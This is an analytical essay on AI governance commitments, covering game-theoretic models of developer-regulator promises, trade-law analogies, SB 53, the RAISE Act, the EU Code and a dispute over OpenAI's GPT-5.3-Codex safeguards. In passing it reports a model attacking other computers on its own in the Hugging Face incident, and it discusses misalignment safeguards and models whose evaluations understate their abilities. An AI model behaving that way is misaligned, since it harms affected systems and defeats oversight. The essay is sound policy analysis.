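The outcomes are almost always inefficient, meaning that some other pair of actions would leave both players better off. If a regulator has chosen exactly the strictness that suits it best, relaxing the rules very slightly would barely hurt the regulator but might help the developer considerably, and the developer could then test a little more in return. The two can't secure that trade with unconditional promises. This problem doesn't appear in the release game because each side has only two actions.

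Bade and colleagues found that making promises gradually, over several rounds, doesn't help in their setting. Their theory doesn't cover games with a short list of separate actions, where Ishii shows that gradual promises can help. In his example, each player has five actions, *a* to *e*. Both players get 1 without commitment, and at most 2 with a single round of promises if neither randomizes its promise. With four rounds, they can reach payoffs of 9 and 10. Player 1 gives up *e*. Player 2 sees this and gives up *d* and *e*, which makes it safe for player 1 to give up *c* and *d* too. Player 2 then gives up everything except *a*. Each step is safe because the other player has already given up the action they could have used to exploit it.

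A developer and a regulator might build up a set of promises in the same way, starting with small ones. This wouldn't help in the version of the release game where the regulator gains from being strict with a tested model. Each side has only two actions in that version, and whichever side was due to give something up last would refuse.

### Only visible differences can support a promise

This section has so far assumed that the regulator knows exactly what the developer ruled out and that the developer cannot cheat. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, asked what a player can commit to when the other side sees only part of that player's behavior. His work comes from security, where a defender places guards every day and an attacker can watch for a long time before acting. The defender can build a reputation for how often it guards a visible post, but not for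 how it divides the remaining guards between two hidden posts, because the attacker never learns that division.

Conitzer groups together the defender's actions that look the same to the attacker. The defender can randomize, choosing each action *r* with probability σ(*r*). The attacker eventually learns the total probability σ(*S*) of each group *S*, but not how the defender divides it among the group's actions. The attacker therefore can't distinguish between two ways of randomizing that give every group the same total.

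A pair of strategies has no undetectable beneficial deviation if the attacker is doing the best it can against the defender's strategy and the defender cannot gain by switching to another strategy that looks the same. Conitzer calls the best such pair for the defender a Stackelberg equilibrium with limited observation. If all actions look alike, this is the defender's best Nash equilibrium, as if it had no power to commit, while the defender can commit to any strategy if every action looks different.

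In his main example, the committing player has four actions, *a* to *d*, and the observer has two, *A* and *B*. The committing player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | *A* | *B* |
|---|---|---|
| ***a*** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| ***b*** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| ***c*** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| ***d*** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the player takes *a*, which is always its best action. The observer replies with *B*, and the player gets 2. If the observer can tell all four actions apart, the player can commit to playing *a* half the time and *b* the other half. *A* is then tied for the observer's best reply, and Conitzer makes the common assumption that the observer breaks ties in the committing player's favor. The observer therefore chooses *A*, and the player gets 6.5 on average.

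Now suppose the observer can't tell *a* from *b*, or *c* from *d*. The player can't credibly promise to play *b*, because it would secretly play *a* instead. It can still commit to how often it chooses from each pair. The best it can do is to play *a* and *d* half the time each, while the observer splits its choices equally between *A* and *B*. The player has no reason to swap *d* for *c*, because each gives it 2.5 on average, and it already prefers *a* to *b*. It gets 3.5 overall, more than with no commitment but far less than with a full one.

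The same reasoning applies to the release game. If the regulator can't tell a relabelled release from a tested one, even a promise that explicitly rules out relabelling achieves nothing. The developer would relabel, the regulator would expect it to, and the payoffs would be (2,1) again. The wording of the promise, which was the problem in the earlier version, is not at fault here.

The developer can still get most of the benefit when the regulator can observe more. Suppose the developer releases many models, and the regulator can see how often it has tested in the past but not whether it has tested the next one. The developer could commit to testing only half of its models. The regulator would then get an average of 1.5 from either set of rules, so it would be just willing to choose the light ones. Compared with testing every model, this would raise the developer's average payoff from 3 to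 3.5 and lower the regulator's from 3 to 1.5. A regulator that can refuse a weak offer should therefore hold out for a promise to test every release.

### What finer observation adds

Conitzer shows that letting the observer distinguish more actions never hurts the committing player. The player can still choose everything it could before, and it has fewer opportunities to cheat, so its promises are easier to believe.

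However, a small improvement in what the observer can distinguish can produce almost all of the benefit. Conitzer constructed games with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which the player gets almost 1 if the observer can tell every action apart, but almost nothing if even two actions look alike. The player would always take the better of those two, so the observer can exploit knowing that the other will never happen. He also constructed games in which the player gets nothing if all its actions look alike, but almost 1 as soon as the observer can make any distinction.

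To find out what is typical, he generated 1,000 random games for each combination of game size and number of groups. Most of the value of commitment came when the observer went from seeing one group to seeing two. These simulations used a version of the model that is much easier to solve, in which a trusted mediator privately recommends an action to each side.

The result is encouraging for a regulator that can check only one or two things, but random games are a poor model of regulation. 

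In a random game, chance determines which actions look alike, but a developer that wants to get around its promise will look for any profitable action that the regulator can't distinguish from compliance.

### When the choice of promises is limited

Conitzer's committing player can choose any pattern of visible behaviour. In practice, a developer may have to pick from a few standard promises that a law or a regulator offers. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, found that a player with only a limited choice of promises can end up worse off than if nobody could promise anything.

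In the model, a leader first publicly picks one set of actions from a fixed menu. Together, the sets on the menu include every action the leader could take. The leader and a follower then act at the same time, with the leader restricted to the set it picked. If the menu has only one set, containing every action, the leader has no power to commit, which economists call the Cournot case. If every set contains a single action, the leader can commit to any action, which is the Stackelberg case.

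In one of their examples, two firms decide how much to produce. Their formula gives the leader about 0.12 with no commitment and 0.40 if it can commit to producing exactly 1 unit. If it can commit only to "less than 1.5" or "1.5 or more", it picks the higher range, produces 1.5 and earns 0.15. Even this coarse commitment helps the leader, though much less than the exact one.

Bizzotto and colleagues proved that if the items on a menu divide the leader's range into intervals that don't overlap, the leader never gets less than its lowest payoff without commitment. Other menus can leave the leader worse off.

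Suppose one item covers quantities above 1/8 and up to 1/3, and the other covers everything else. The leader would like to produce 5/11, as it would without commitment, and the second item allows that. But the follower may expect a leader that picks this item to produce only 1/8, and so produce a lot. The leader would then want to produce about 0.23, which the second item rules out. Its best permitted quantity is 1/8, so the follower's expectation is correct. To avoid this, the leader picks the first item, produces 1/3 and earns about 0.08, a third less than with no commitment. This loss isn't certain, because the same menu also has an equilibrium in which the leader produces 5/11. This kind of harm can arise when each firm reacts strongly to what it expects the other to do.

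Overlapping menu items can also leave the leader worse off if the original game has several equilibria. In another example, two firms want to locate their plants near each other along a line from 0 to 1. The leader gets 0.5 if both choose the middle. If the menu offers only "0 to 0.75" and "0.25 to 1", the leader can end up at the edge of whichever range it picks and get about 0.34.

If the menu includes the option of making no commitment, the leader can always secure at least the lowest payoff it could get without commitment. Adding items to a menu while keeping the old ones also can't push the leader below the lowest payoff it risked before. But replacing the old items with narrower ones can make the leader worse off, even when none of them overlap. A regulator that offers developers standard promises would therefore do well to let them decline, and to offer more precise versions alongside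 the existing ones.

### Assumptions that real cases break

These models assume that each side knows the other's payoffs. The two main versions of the release game differ only in the regulator's payoff from applying strict rules to a tested model. A developer that makes the promise gets 3 if it faces the more accommodating regulator and 1 if it faces the other, and it gets 2 without a promise. If it doesn't know which regulator it faces, it should promise only if it thinks the more accommodating one is more likely. A new administration or a serious accident could change the odds after the developer has bound itself.

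Conitzer's model also depends on a long record of behaviour. An attacker can watch an airport for months, but a developer may release only a few frontier models a year, too few for a regulator to learn much about how often the developer tests. The release game leaves out rival developers, and in a race to release first, testing could lower a developer's payoff by far more than one point.

Bade and colleagues assume that breaking a commitment is either impossible or too damaging to consider. Suppose instead that the developer expects to lose only half a point for breaking its promise, given the chance that it won't be caught. An untested release would then give it 3.5 points under light rules and 1.5 under strict ones, still more than testing would in either case. The regulator would expect an untested release and choose strict rules, leaving the developer with 1.5 points, less than if it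 had never promised. A developer that wants to benefit from a promise therefore has a reason to want it properly enforced.

The theoretical models also fix the list of actions in advance. A developer that promises in January to give up untested releases may by June have a new way of selling access to an AI model, one that neither side could have listed. The promise would still rule out the same actions, but the developer might no longer need any of them.

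## Which decisions to bind

A developer makes hundreds of decisions while building a model, and a narrow commitment can restrict only a few. A decision is a good candidate for binding if it meets five criteria: it can lead to grave or irreversible harm, the regulator and developer can define a trigger, outsiders can observe whether the developer complied, the developer has few substitutes for what it gives up, and the promise stays tolerable if circumstances change.

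A fixed rule removes the chance to decide case by case, so it makes most sense when the harm would be severe and nobody could repair it afterwards. One measure of severity is SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Advance commitments are less suited to harms that build up through many small incidents. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that detecting and responding to those harms may work better.

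A trigger is definable if two people with the same evidence would agree on whether a model had crossed it. They would agree on whether a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, but they could disagree on whether it was dangerous.

As the release game showed, a promise to test achieves nothing if the regulator can't tell whether the developer kept it, or if the developer can do the same harm just as profitably in another way.

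The burden of keeping a promise can change after the developer makes it. New tests might show that a whole class of models is safer than expected. The developer would then have to follow a rule that no longer makes sense, break it, or renegotiate it. A developer could tolerate a four-week delay in most circumstances, but a permanent ban on training larger models could turn out to be an enormous mistake.

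A decision that is hard to observe or has close substitutes may not be worth binding, however grave the harm. Cost is easier to deal with because careful drafting can reduce it.

### What trade agreements leave out

Economists have studied a similar choice in international trade. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit tariffs (taxes on imports) but leave governments free to choose most domestic policies. Maggi (2011), in *Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts*, describes a model he built with Henrik Horn and Robert Staiger to explain why. A contract is incomplete if it leaves out some of the relevant decisions or circumstances.

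In the model, an agreement costs more to negotiate and draft if it restricts more policies or provides for more circumstances. Governments can save money by leaving a policy out, which gives each of them discretion over it. They can also save by restricting a policy without listing exceptions, but the agreement is then rigid and its rules will sometimes fit badly.

A government can favour its own producers with a tariff or a domestic subsidy. Horn, Maggi and Staiger found that it never makes sense to restrict subsidies while leaving tariffs free. Restricting only tariffs makes sense if countries have little power over world prices, if they trade little, or if subsidies are a poor substitute for tariffs. Li and Ker (2011) reached consistent results in a model that includes domestic politics.

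The same reasoning can help a regulator decide whether a promise about release should also cover internal use. Suppose clauses on both would prevent 10 units of harm, and negotiating and monitoring each clause takes resources equivalent to 3 units. If internal use is a poor substitute for release, the release clause might prevent 8 units by itself. The second clause would prevent only 2 more, so the parties should leave it out. If internal use is a close substitute, the release clause might prevent only 4 units by itself. The second clause would then prevent another 6, so the parties should include it.

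Which decisions should be bound can change over time. Maggi suggests that growing trade made discretion over subsidies more harmful, which could explain why the WTO restricts some domestic subsidies that the earlier General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) did not. A promise that covers only the release of models could become outdated in the same way if developers came to earn as much from using their models internally as from selling access to them.

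The model also explains two common ways of making trade rules less rigid. Governments agree on maximum tariffs instead of exact ones, and escape clauses let them raise tariffs temporarily in certain circumstances. Allowing higher tariffs when imports surge can be worthwhile, because governments are most tempted then to get around the agreement with subsidies. A developer could similarly promise at least four weeks of testing instead of exactly four, with a stated exception for emergencies such as an urgent security fix.

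Someone still has to decide cases that the text doesn't cover. In later work, Maggi and Staiger found that the best approach depends on how accurate the court's information is. If it is accurate, the parties should leave gaps for the court to fill. If it is poor, they should write a vague or rigid agreement and forbid the court to complete it. In between, they should use vague language and let the court interpret it. They should never let the court cancel a clearly stated obligation. A judge with little technical knowledge is therefore a poor choice to decide what "adequate testing" means, although a specialist agency might be able to.

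Another option is to let a government break its promise if it pays compensation. Maggi and Staiger found that this tends to work better when the parties are very uncertain how much they would jointly gain from free trade, and that a firm entitlement is better when they are fairly sure. Compensation is much less useful for AI commitments about catastrophic harm, because a developer can't recover every copy of a model's weights the way a country can reverse a tariff increase.

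### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment reduces rigidity by restricting the developer only once a model has a specified capability. It has to specify a trigger, the action it requires, and the evidence that will settle whether the developer has reached the trigger and taken the action.

In the Carnegie Endowment's weapons example, a developer whose model reaches the trigger may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting advice on making the weapon. It must also store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

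Since evaluators can't run the real experiment, they must choose among substitutes that vary in cost and realism. They could ask volunteers to carry out laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of making a weapon but use a harmless organism. They could also have a human expert stand in for a future model, advising one group of novices over a chat program while another group works without help. This would show which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, though it would not measure any actual model. Researchers could turn the transcripts into quick automated tests.

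Such tests can understate or overstate what a model can do. A model may do badly because the evaluators prompted it poorly or didn't give it the right tools, and it may do well because it memorized similar problems during training. A developer that wants to avoid the trigger has a reason to understate its model's abilities. The commitment should therefore specify who runs the tests, which version of the model they test, and how much time and access they get.

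There must also be evidence that the required action works. For safeguards against misuse, the developer can hire a red team, a group of testers who try to get dangerous help from the model, and accept the safeguards only if the team fails. Security is harder to assess because one weak point can undo many precautions. The primer recommends starting from guidelines by RAND, a research organization, on how much protection model weights need against different kinds of attacker.

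If-then commitments can appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Someone who expects dangerous models next year gets protection by then, while someone who thinks they will never arrive gives up little beyond the cost of testing. A developer gives up more if its competitors don't make the same commitment. The Carnegie Endowment therefore suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, letting a developer stop complying if a noncompliant rival is close to building a more capable model. The clause makes the commitment less risky to make, but also easier to abandon. If the developer alone judges how close its rivals are, it can invoke the clause almost whenever it likes.

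### Compute, capability, revenue and events

A compute trigger is easy to define, and it can apply early because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it. But compute is a fairly poor indicator of danger. As training methods improve, a model trained below the threshold may match an older one trained well above it, so lawmakers have to keep revising the threshold. A developer may also be able to split its training into runs below the threshold.

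A capability trigger is tied more closely to the harm itself. It applies to a small model that turns out to be dangerous but not to a huge one that turns out to be harmless. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so the trigger can't easily govern the decision to start training. It also depends heavily on the quality of the tests.

Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply. Auditors already check it, so it is hard to dispute, but it has little to do with danger. A new company that raised $5 billion from investors and spent it all on training could have almost no revenue. A threshold based on the previous year's revenue would exempt it from most duties until after its products had sold well.

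An event trigger, such as a serious accident or the theft of a model, requires no forecast. It usually comes too late to prevent the harm, so it is better suited to reporting and repair. It also depends on the developer noticing the event and admitting to it.

Lawmakers combine these triggers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's definition of a covered model. Lawmakers also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

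The change may have left some distilled models uncovered. The version signed in December 2025 also covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's output (distillation) if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. California's law doesn't explicitly cover such models, as JD Supra noted. New York has adopted California's approach to which models are covered, so its final law probably doesn't either. A distilled model can have similar capabilities to the larger one while using far less compute.

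The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The ten thousand chips from the earlier example would reach it in under 12 days instead of 116. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

| | What it binds | Threshold | What it leaves free |
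|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Publishing and following a safety framework; publishing a report by the time of each release; reporting critical incidents within 15 days | Models above 10^26 operations; most heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Where to set danger thresholds; whether to train, use or release a model, unless the developer's own framework restricts it |
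| **RAISE Act** | Publishing a safety framework; reporting critical incidents within 72 hours | The same compute and revenue thresholds | Where to set danger thresholds, and most decisions about training and release |
| **EU Code of Practice, safety chapter** | Writing and following a safety framework; reporting to the Commission before release; going ahead only if the developer finds the risks acceptable | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Whether to sign; which level of risk is acceptable; how to reduce it |

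The two American laws mostly bind what a developer writes and publishes. Both require a developer to publish its approach to setting thresholds for catastrophic risk, as Davis Polk points out, but neither bans the release of models above a set capability level. The EU Code is stricter because a signatory must hold back a model if it finds the risks unacceptable, but the signatory still defines "unacceptable".

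The clearest numerical difference between the American laws is in the reporting deadline that an incident triggers. Developers have 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White. The shorter deadline gives the authorities a better chance of limiting the damage, though developers will know less about the incident when they report it.

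### Four candidates

The table below grades four decisions on the five criteria, where "good" means that the decision suits a binding promise.

| | Grave or irreversible harm | Definable trigger | Observable | Few substitutes | Tolerable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting a training run** | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| **Internal deployment** | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor |
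| **External release** | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| **Protecting model weights** | Good | Fair | Poor | Good | Good |

Starting a training run does little harm in itself, but every later danger depends on it. A promise to stay below a compute limit has a clear trigger, and outsiders might notice the large amount of hardware that a big run needs. But the developer could get around the limit by improving an existing model, distilling a larger one or dividing up the work. A mistaken promise could also mean a serious loss, because the developer would give up a model that might have been harmless before anyone could test it.

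Internal deployment can cause grave harm long before customers see a model. Internal deployment is also hard to define, because a developer has to run a model to test it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test, so a promise that covered internal use but exempted testing might not have applied to it. Without the exemption, the promise could prevent the tests that would reveal a danger. Outsiders also see little of what happens inside a developer, and a broad restriction could stop much of its research. A more specific promise, such as not connecting an untested model to the internet, would do better on several of these criteria.

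External release is the easiest of the four to observe, since customers have to be able to find the product. The harm is hardest to reverse when the developer publishes the weights. A developer that offers access only through its own servers can withdraw the model, though it can't undo what users have already done with it. Even if release is restricted, the developer can still use the model internally or describe a release as something else. A short delay for testing has limited downsides, but a ban on publishing weights has larger ones, because other researchers and companies can benefit greatly from open models. The Carnegie Endowment argues that some risks may justify tighter security for a company's own models without justifying the loss of those benefits.

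Protecting weights guards against theft, which is as hard to reverse as publication. It also has no good substitute, because being careful about release can't make up for poor protection. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer has only wasted some money and inconvenienced its staff. The same security would help against dangers that nobody has foreseen. The main problem is that outsiders can't see the protection, and publishing every detail of it could help an attacker.

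External release is therefore the best decision to bind when a regulator can only observe the developer from outside. If the regulator can send in an inspector, binding the protection of weights is at least as good. A compute trigger could set when the developer starts preparing, and a capability trigger could determine which protections it needs.

### Is a narrow promise easier to agree?

The case for narrow commitments is that they are easier to agree on, take less work to verify, and do less harm if they turn out to be mistaken.

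An agreement that binds one decision is easier to write than one that binds fifty, because the regulator and the developer need fewer experts, definitions and exceptions. They can also agree on what to do about a dangerous capability without agreeing on when it will appear.

However, the parties can most easily agree on promises that change nothing, and they can make such promises as broad as they like. Fifteen companies signed the eight White House commitments within about two months of their announcement in July 2023, and Apple joined a year later. Those commitments covered topics from bug bounties to climate change but had no penalties.

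New York's experience also shows that lawmakers can reach agreement by weakening a law. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to approve the RAISE Act only if it was amended. Morrison Foerster reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but kept most of the main transparency rules.

Narrowness probably makes a strict commitment easier to agree on. A developer might accept a large penalty for breaking one rule it understands, but not for breaking any of fifty rules it doesn't. But ease of agreement alone is a poor measure of whether a commitment succeeds.

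### Is it cheaper to verify?

A verifier who has to check only one bound decision can ignore most of what a company does. Precise wording also helps, because the verifier doesn't have to work out what the commitment meant before checking whether the company kept it.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, show how difficult it can be to judge whether companies have kept broad promises. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

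Some of the companies' promises, such as the one to protect children, were too vague to test properly. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any reasonable step towards a vague goal, so a point did not necessarily mean that the company had met the goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms can prevent anyone from detecting abuse.

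The average score was 53.3 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83.3 percent and Apple lowest at 13.3 percent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The paper gives the average as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies each earned at most two of the three points, which limits the average to 20.8 percent.

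These scores measure disclosure, so they can't show that eleven companies had poor security. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would have scored zero, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. Some signatories don't develop many models of their own. The highest average, 92.2 percent for labelling AI-generated images and audio, is inflated because companies that didn't make image or audio models passed automatically. The average among the eight that did was 83.9 percent.

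The study suggests that a narrow promise can still be hard to verify, though it doesn't compare narrow commitments with broad ones. A promise to protect model weights covers a single subject, yet the public could learn very little about whether companies had kept it. A verifier may also have to look well beyond the bound decision to find out whether the developer has substituted something else. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it, and that companies publish what they have done.

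### Is it less harmful if it turns out to be wrong?

A mistaken rule about one decision does less damage than the same mistake applied to everything a company does. This matters in a new field, where a regulator may not learn whether a practice is dangerous until it is hard to control.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this problem as a race. Each round, two teams choose whether to develop AI safely or unsafely. Safe development costs 1 unit a round, while unsafe development costs nothing and is one and a half times as fast. The teams share 4 units of income each round in proportion to their speed. The race takes about 100 rounds at the safe speed, and the winner gets 10,000 units, which the teams share if they finish together. A team that wins by unsafe development risks a disaster that wipes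 out all its gains.

With a 50 percent chance of disaster, the model's formulas give two safe teams an average of 51 units each per round and two unsafe teams 38.5 each. If only one team is unsafe, it gets 76.2 and its safe rival gets 0.6, so each team is tempted to be unsafe even though two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, two unsafe teams would get 61.6 each, more than two safe ones, so punishing unsafe development would leave both teams worse off.

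Because large prizes dominate the payoffs, the boundaries depend almost entirely on speed. At these settings, the teams are collectively better off being unsafe if the risk is below about 33 percent. Above about 78 percent, safe development prevails without any help. The teams need something to keep them safe only between those levels, and a regulator may not know whether the real risk falls there.

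Han and colleagues then let teams sign a mutual commitment to safety, which takes effect only if both sign. A team that signs and cheats loses 1 unit of speed, while a team that refuses to sign faces no penalty. They calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 teams that tend to copy those doing well. At low risk, most teams openly refused to sign and accepted the risk. In the lower part of the middle range, most signed, kept the commitment and punished cheats. At higher risks, most developed safely without signing.

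In the middle range, players gained no advantage by refusing to sign, because those who signed and punished cheats also developed unsafely against anyone who refused. The commitment worked as a conditional promise, much like the paired promises in the release game. Cheats could survive if punishing them slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. The results were similar when an outside institution punished cheats, though a weaker penalty gave less protection in the middle range.

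The model gives some support to the idea that a limited commitment can do less harm than a general penalty when nobody knows the risk. However, it tests the freedom to stay out of a commitment, and it has only one decision to bind. It also assumes that cheats are caught. Most importantly, a disaster in the model hurts only the team that caused it. If a disaster also killed members of the public, unsafe development would stop being best for everyone at a risk much lower than 33 percent, and a developer's freedom to refuse a commitment would be harder to defend.

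### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A narrow rule can also do harm by changing behavior it doesn't cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a general-purpose developer that builds a model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. Each can invest in making the product safer, and they share the revenue.

In the simplest version, the developer first raises safety from zero to *x*, at a cost of *x*². The specialist then raises it to *y*, at a cost of (*y* − *x*)². The finished product earns revenue equal to *y*, so customers pay more for a safer product. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, the developer chooses *x* = 0.25 and the specialist raises safety to *y* = 0.5. Each company earns a profit of 0.1875.

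Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.49, slightly less than it was already delivering. The developer can stop investing because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business.

The same formulas show that the loss of safety can be larger. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 would reduce it by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 can't reduce safety because it requires more than the companies were already providing. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak minimum for the specialist will reduce safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

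Rules for both companies can work much better. In another example, the regulator requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1. With an equal split, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both would have liked to invest this much without regulation, but neither could trust the other to do it.

The result depends on the model's assumptions that companies always comply and that customers pay for safety. If customers couldn't tell how safe a product was, the companies might invest almost nothing in safety without regulation, so even a weak minimum would be an improvement. The model also barely applies to a promise that a developer makes about its own releases, since the developer wouldn't be passing the work to another company.

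A regulator may want rules for how businesses use AI but none for the companies that build the models. Such rules may be narrow, but they give developers a reason to leave safety to their customers. Adding one requirement for developers could prevent this, and the regulation would still be much narrower than a licensing system.

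## How the freedom left open can defeat a commitment

A developer can keep the release promise to the letter and still cause the harm it was meant to prevent, through a decision the commitment doesn't restrict. This is circumvention, and the relabelled release in the earlier game was an example.

The table shows five ways in which the promise to wait for an outside evaluator's report could fail, each with a possible remedy.

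| Route | How the release promise could fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Substituting a free action** | The developer keeps the model inside the company and sells the work it does | A right to complain about lawful acts that defeat the promise |
| **Reclassifying the model** | The developer treats a new model as an update of one the evaluator has already examined | Definitions based on function |
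| **Moving the activity** | An affiliated company finishes training the model and releases it | Adding up what affiliated companies do |
| **Hiding it among permitted activity** | The developer describes a sale to customers as a test | Notice when permitted activity changes |
| **Revising the commitment** | The developer drops the promise shortly before a release | An itemized list of changes, and a delay before they take effect |

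Every remedy takes away some of the freedom the developer meant to keep, so a commitment that closed all five routes completely would no longer be narrow.

### Substitution and the test ban

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The treaty left them an obvious substitute, since they could still test underground as long as no radioactive debris spread beyond their own borders. The two superpowers went on to carry out more than a thousand underground tests.

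Whether the treaty failed depends on what it was for. In the preamble, the three governments gave an agreement on general and complete disarmament as their principal aim, and wrote that they also wanted to end all nuclear tests and the radioactive contamination of the environment. The treaty did much to reduce contamination, because the three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere, although France and China hadn't joined and continued, France until 1974 and China until 1980. It did much less to slow the development of weapons, because governments could test new warheads underground.

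The governments knew this when they signed. They had tried to negotiate a ban on all tests, but instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many inspections to allow. President Kennedy then helped win the Senate's approval for the treaty by assuring it that underground testing would continue.

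A substitute defeats a commitment if it causes the harm the commitment was meant to prevent and the other side did not knowingly accept the substitute. Suppose the release promise is meant to keep malicious customers from getting advice on weapons. Using the model only inside the company is then mostly acceptable, since those customers can't reach it. But if the promise is meant to stop a model from attacking other computers on its own, internal use can be just as dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The developer and the regulator should write down the purpose of the promise and any substitutes they have agreed to accept. This restricts the developer very little and makes later disputes much easier to settle.

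### Complaints about lawful acts

Nobody can list every substitute in advance. Trade law has a procedure for those the parties missed. Under Article XXIII of the GATT, a government can complain about a measure that takes away a benefit it expected from the agreement, even if the measure breaks no rule. This is called a non-violation complaint.

In an early case, Australia gave Chile a tariff concession on sodium nitrate, a fertilizer, in 1947. Australia was then subsidizing both sodium nitrate and a competing fertilizer, ammonium sulphate. In 1949, it ended the sodium nitrate subsidy but kept the other. A GATT working party found in 1950 that Australia had broken no rule, but that Chile could reasonably have expected the two fertilizers to keep receiving similar treatment. The working party recommended that Australia look for a way to remove the disadvantage to Chile's product.

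Under current WTO rules, a government that loses such a case can keep its measure but must work out an adjustment with the other side, which can include compensation. The complaining government must justify its case in detail and show that it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure when it negotiated the concession. These complaints rarely succeed. In 1998, for example, a WTO panel rejected an American claim that Japanese measures on the distribution of photographic film had cancelled out the benefit of tariff cuts.

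A commitment about AI could include a similar clause. Suppose a developer does not release its model but uses it to run a service that does customers' work for them. If the regulator could show that it had not foreseen the service, and that the service created much the same risk as a release, the developer would have to negotiate an adjustment, such as getting an evaluator's report on the model anyway. The developer would face no penalty, because it had kept its promise. A regulator that had knowingly accepted such services could not complain, just as no party to the test ban could have complained about underground tests.

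The clause could protect developers too. A regulator might finish its review within the promised 30 days and then hold up the release under a different power. The developer could complain that this defeated the purpose of the deadline.

If the regulator might reopen the bargain over something that breaks no rule, the developer can't be sure of the freedom it kept or plan a new product with confidence. The strict conditions in trade law limit this uncertainty, but they also make the remedy slow and unreliable, and an adjustment made a year later does little about a catastrophe that has already happened.

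### What counts as the same model

In February 2026, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, led to a public argument over what a trigger in the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) meant. The framework sets out how OpenAI handles models with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out.

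The rating could have required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, as well as protection against hackers. According to the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, cybersecurity is the only category that triggers these safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. That would have broken SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its own framework. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy.

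Two admissions in the system card weakened OpenAI's reply. The company called its framework's wording ambiguous and accepted that it could seem to require safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It also acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. OpenAI had therefore decided both what the trigger meant and whether the model had reached it.

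The other evidence is mixed. OpenAI thought its monitoring of the model's internal use suggested a low tendency toward misalignment, though it conceded that this monitoring would not have been an adequate safeguard. Testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. The test measured hacking skill, and the experts may have guided the model, but the finding makes it seem less certain that the model lacks long-range autonomy.

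Critics also rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The public never got a ruling. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, still reported only that some people had claimed a violation.

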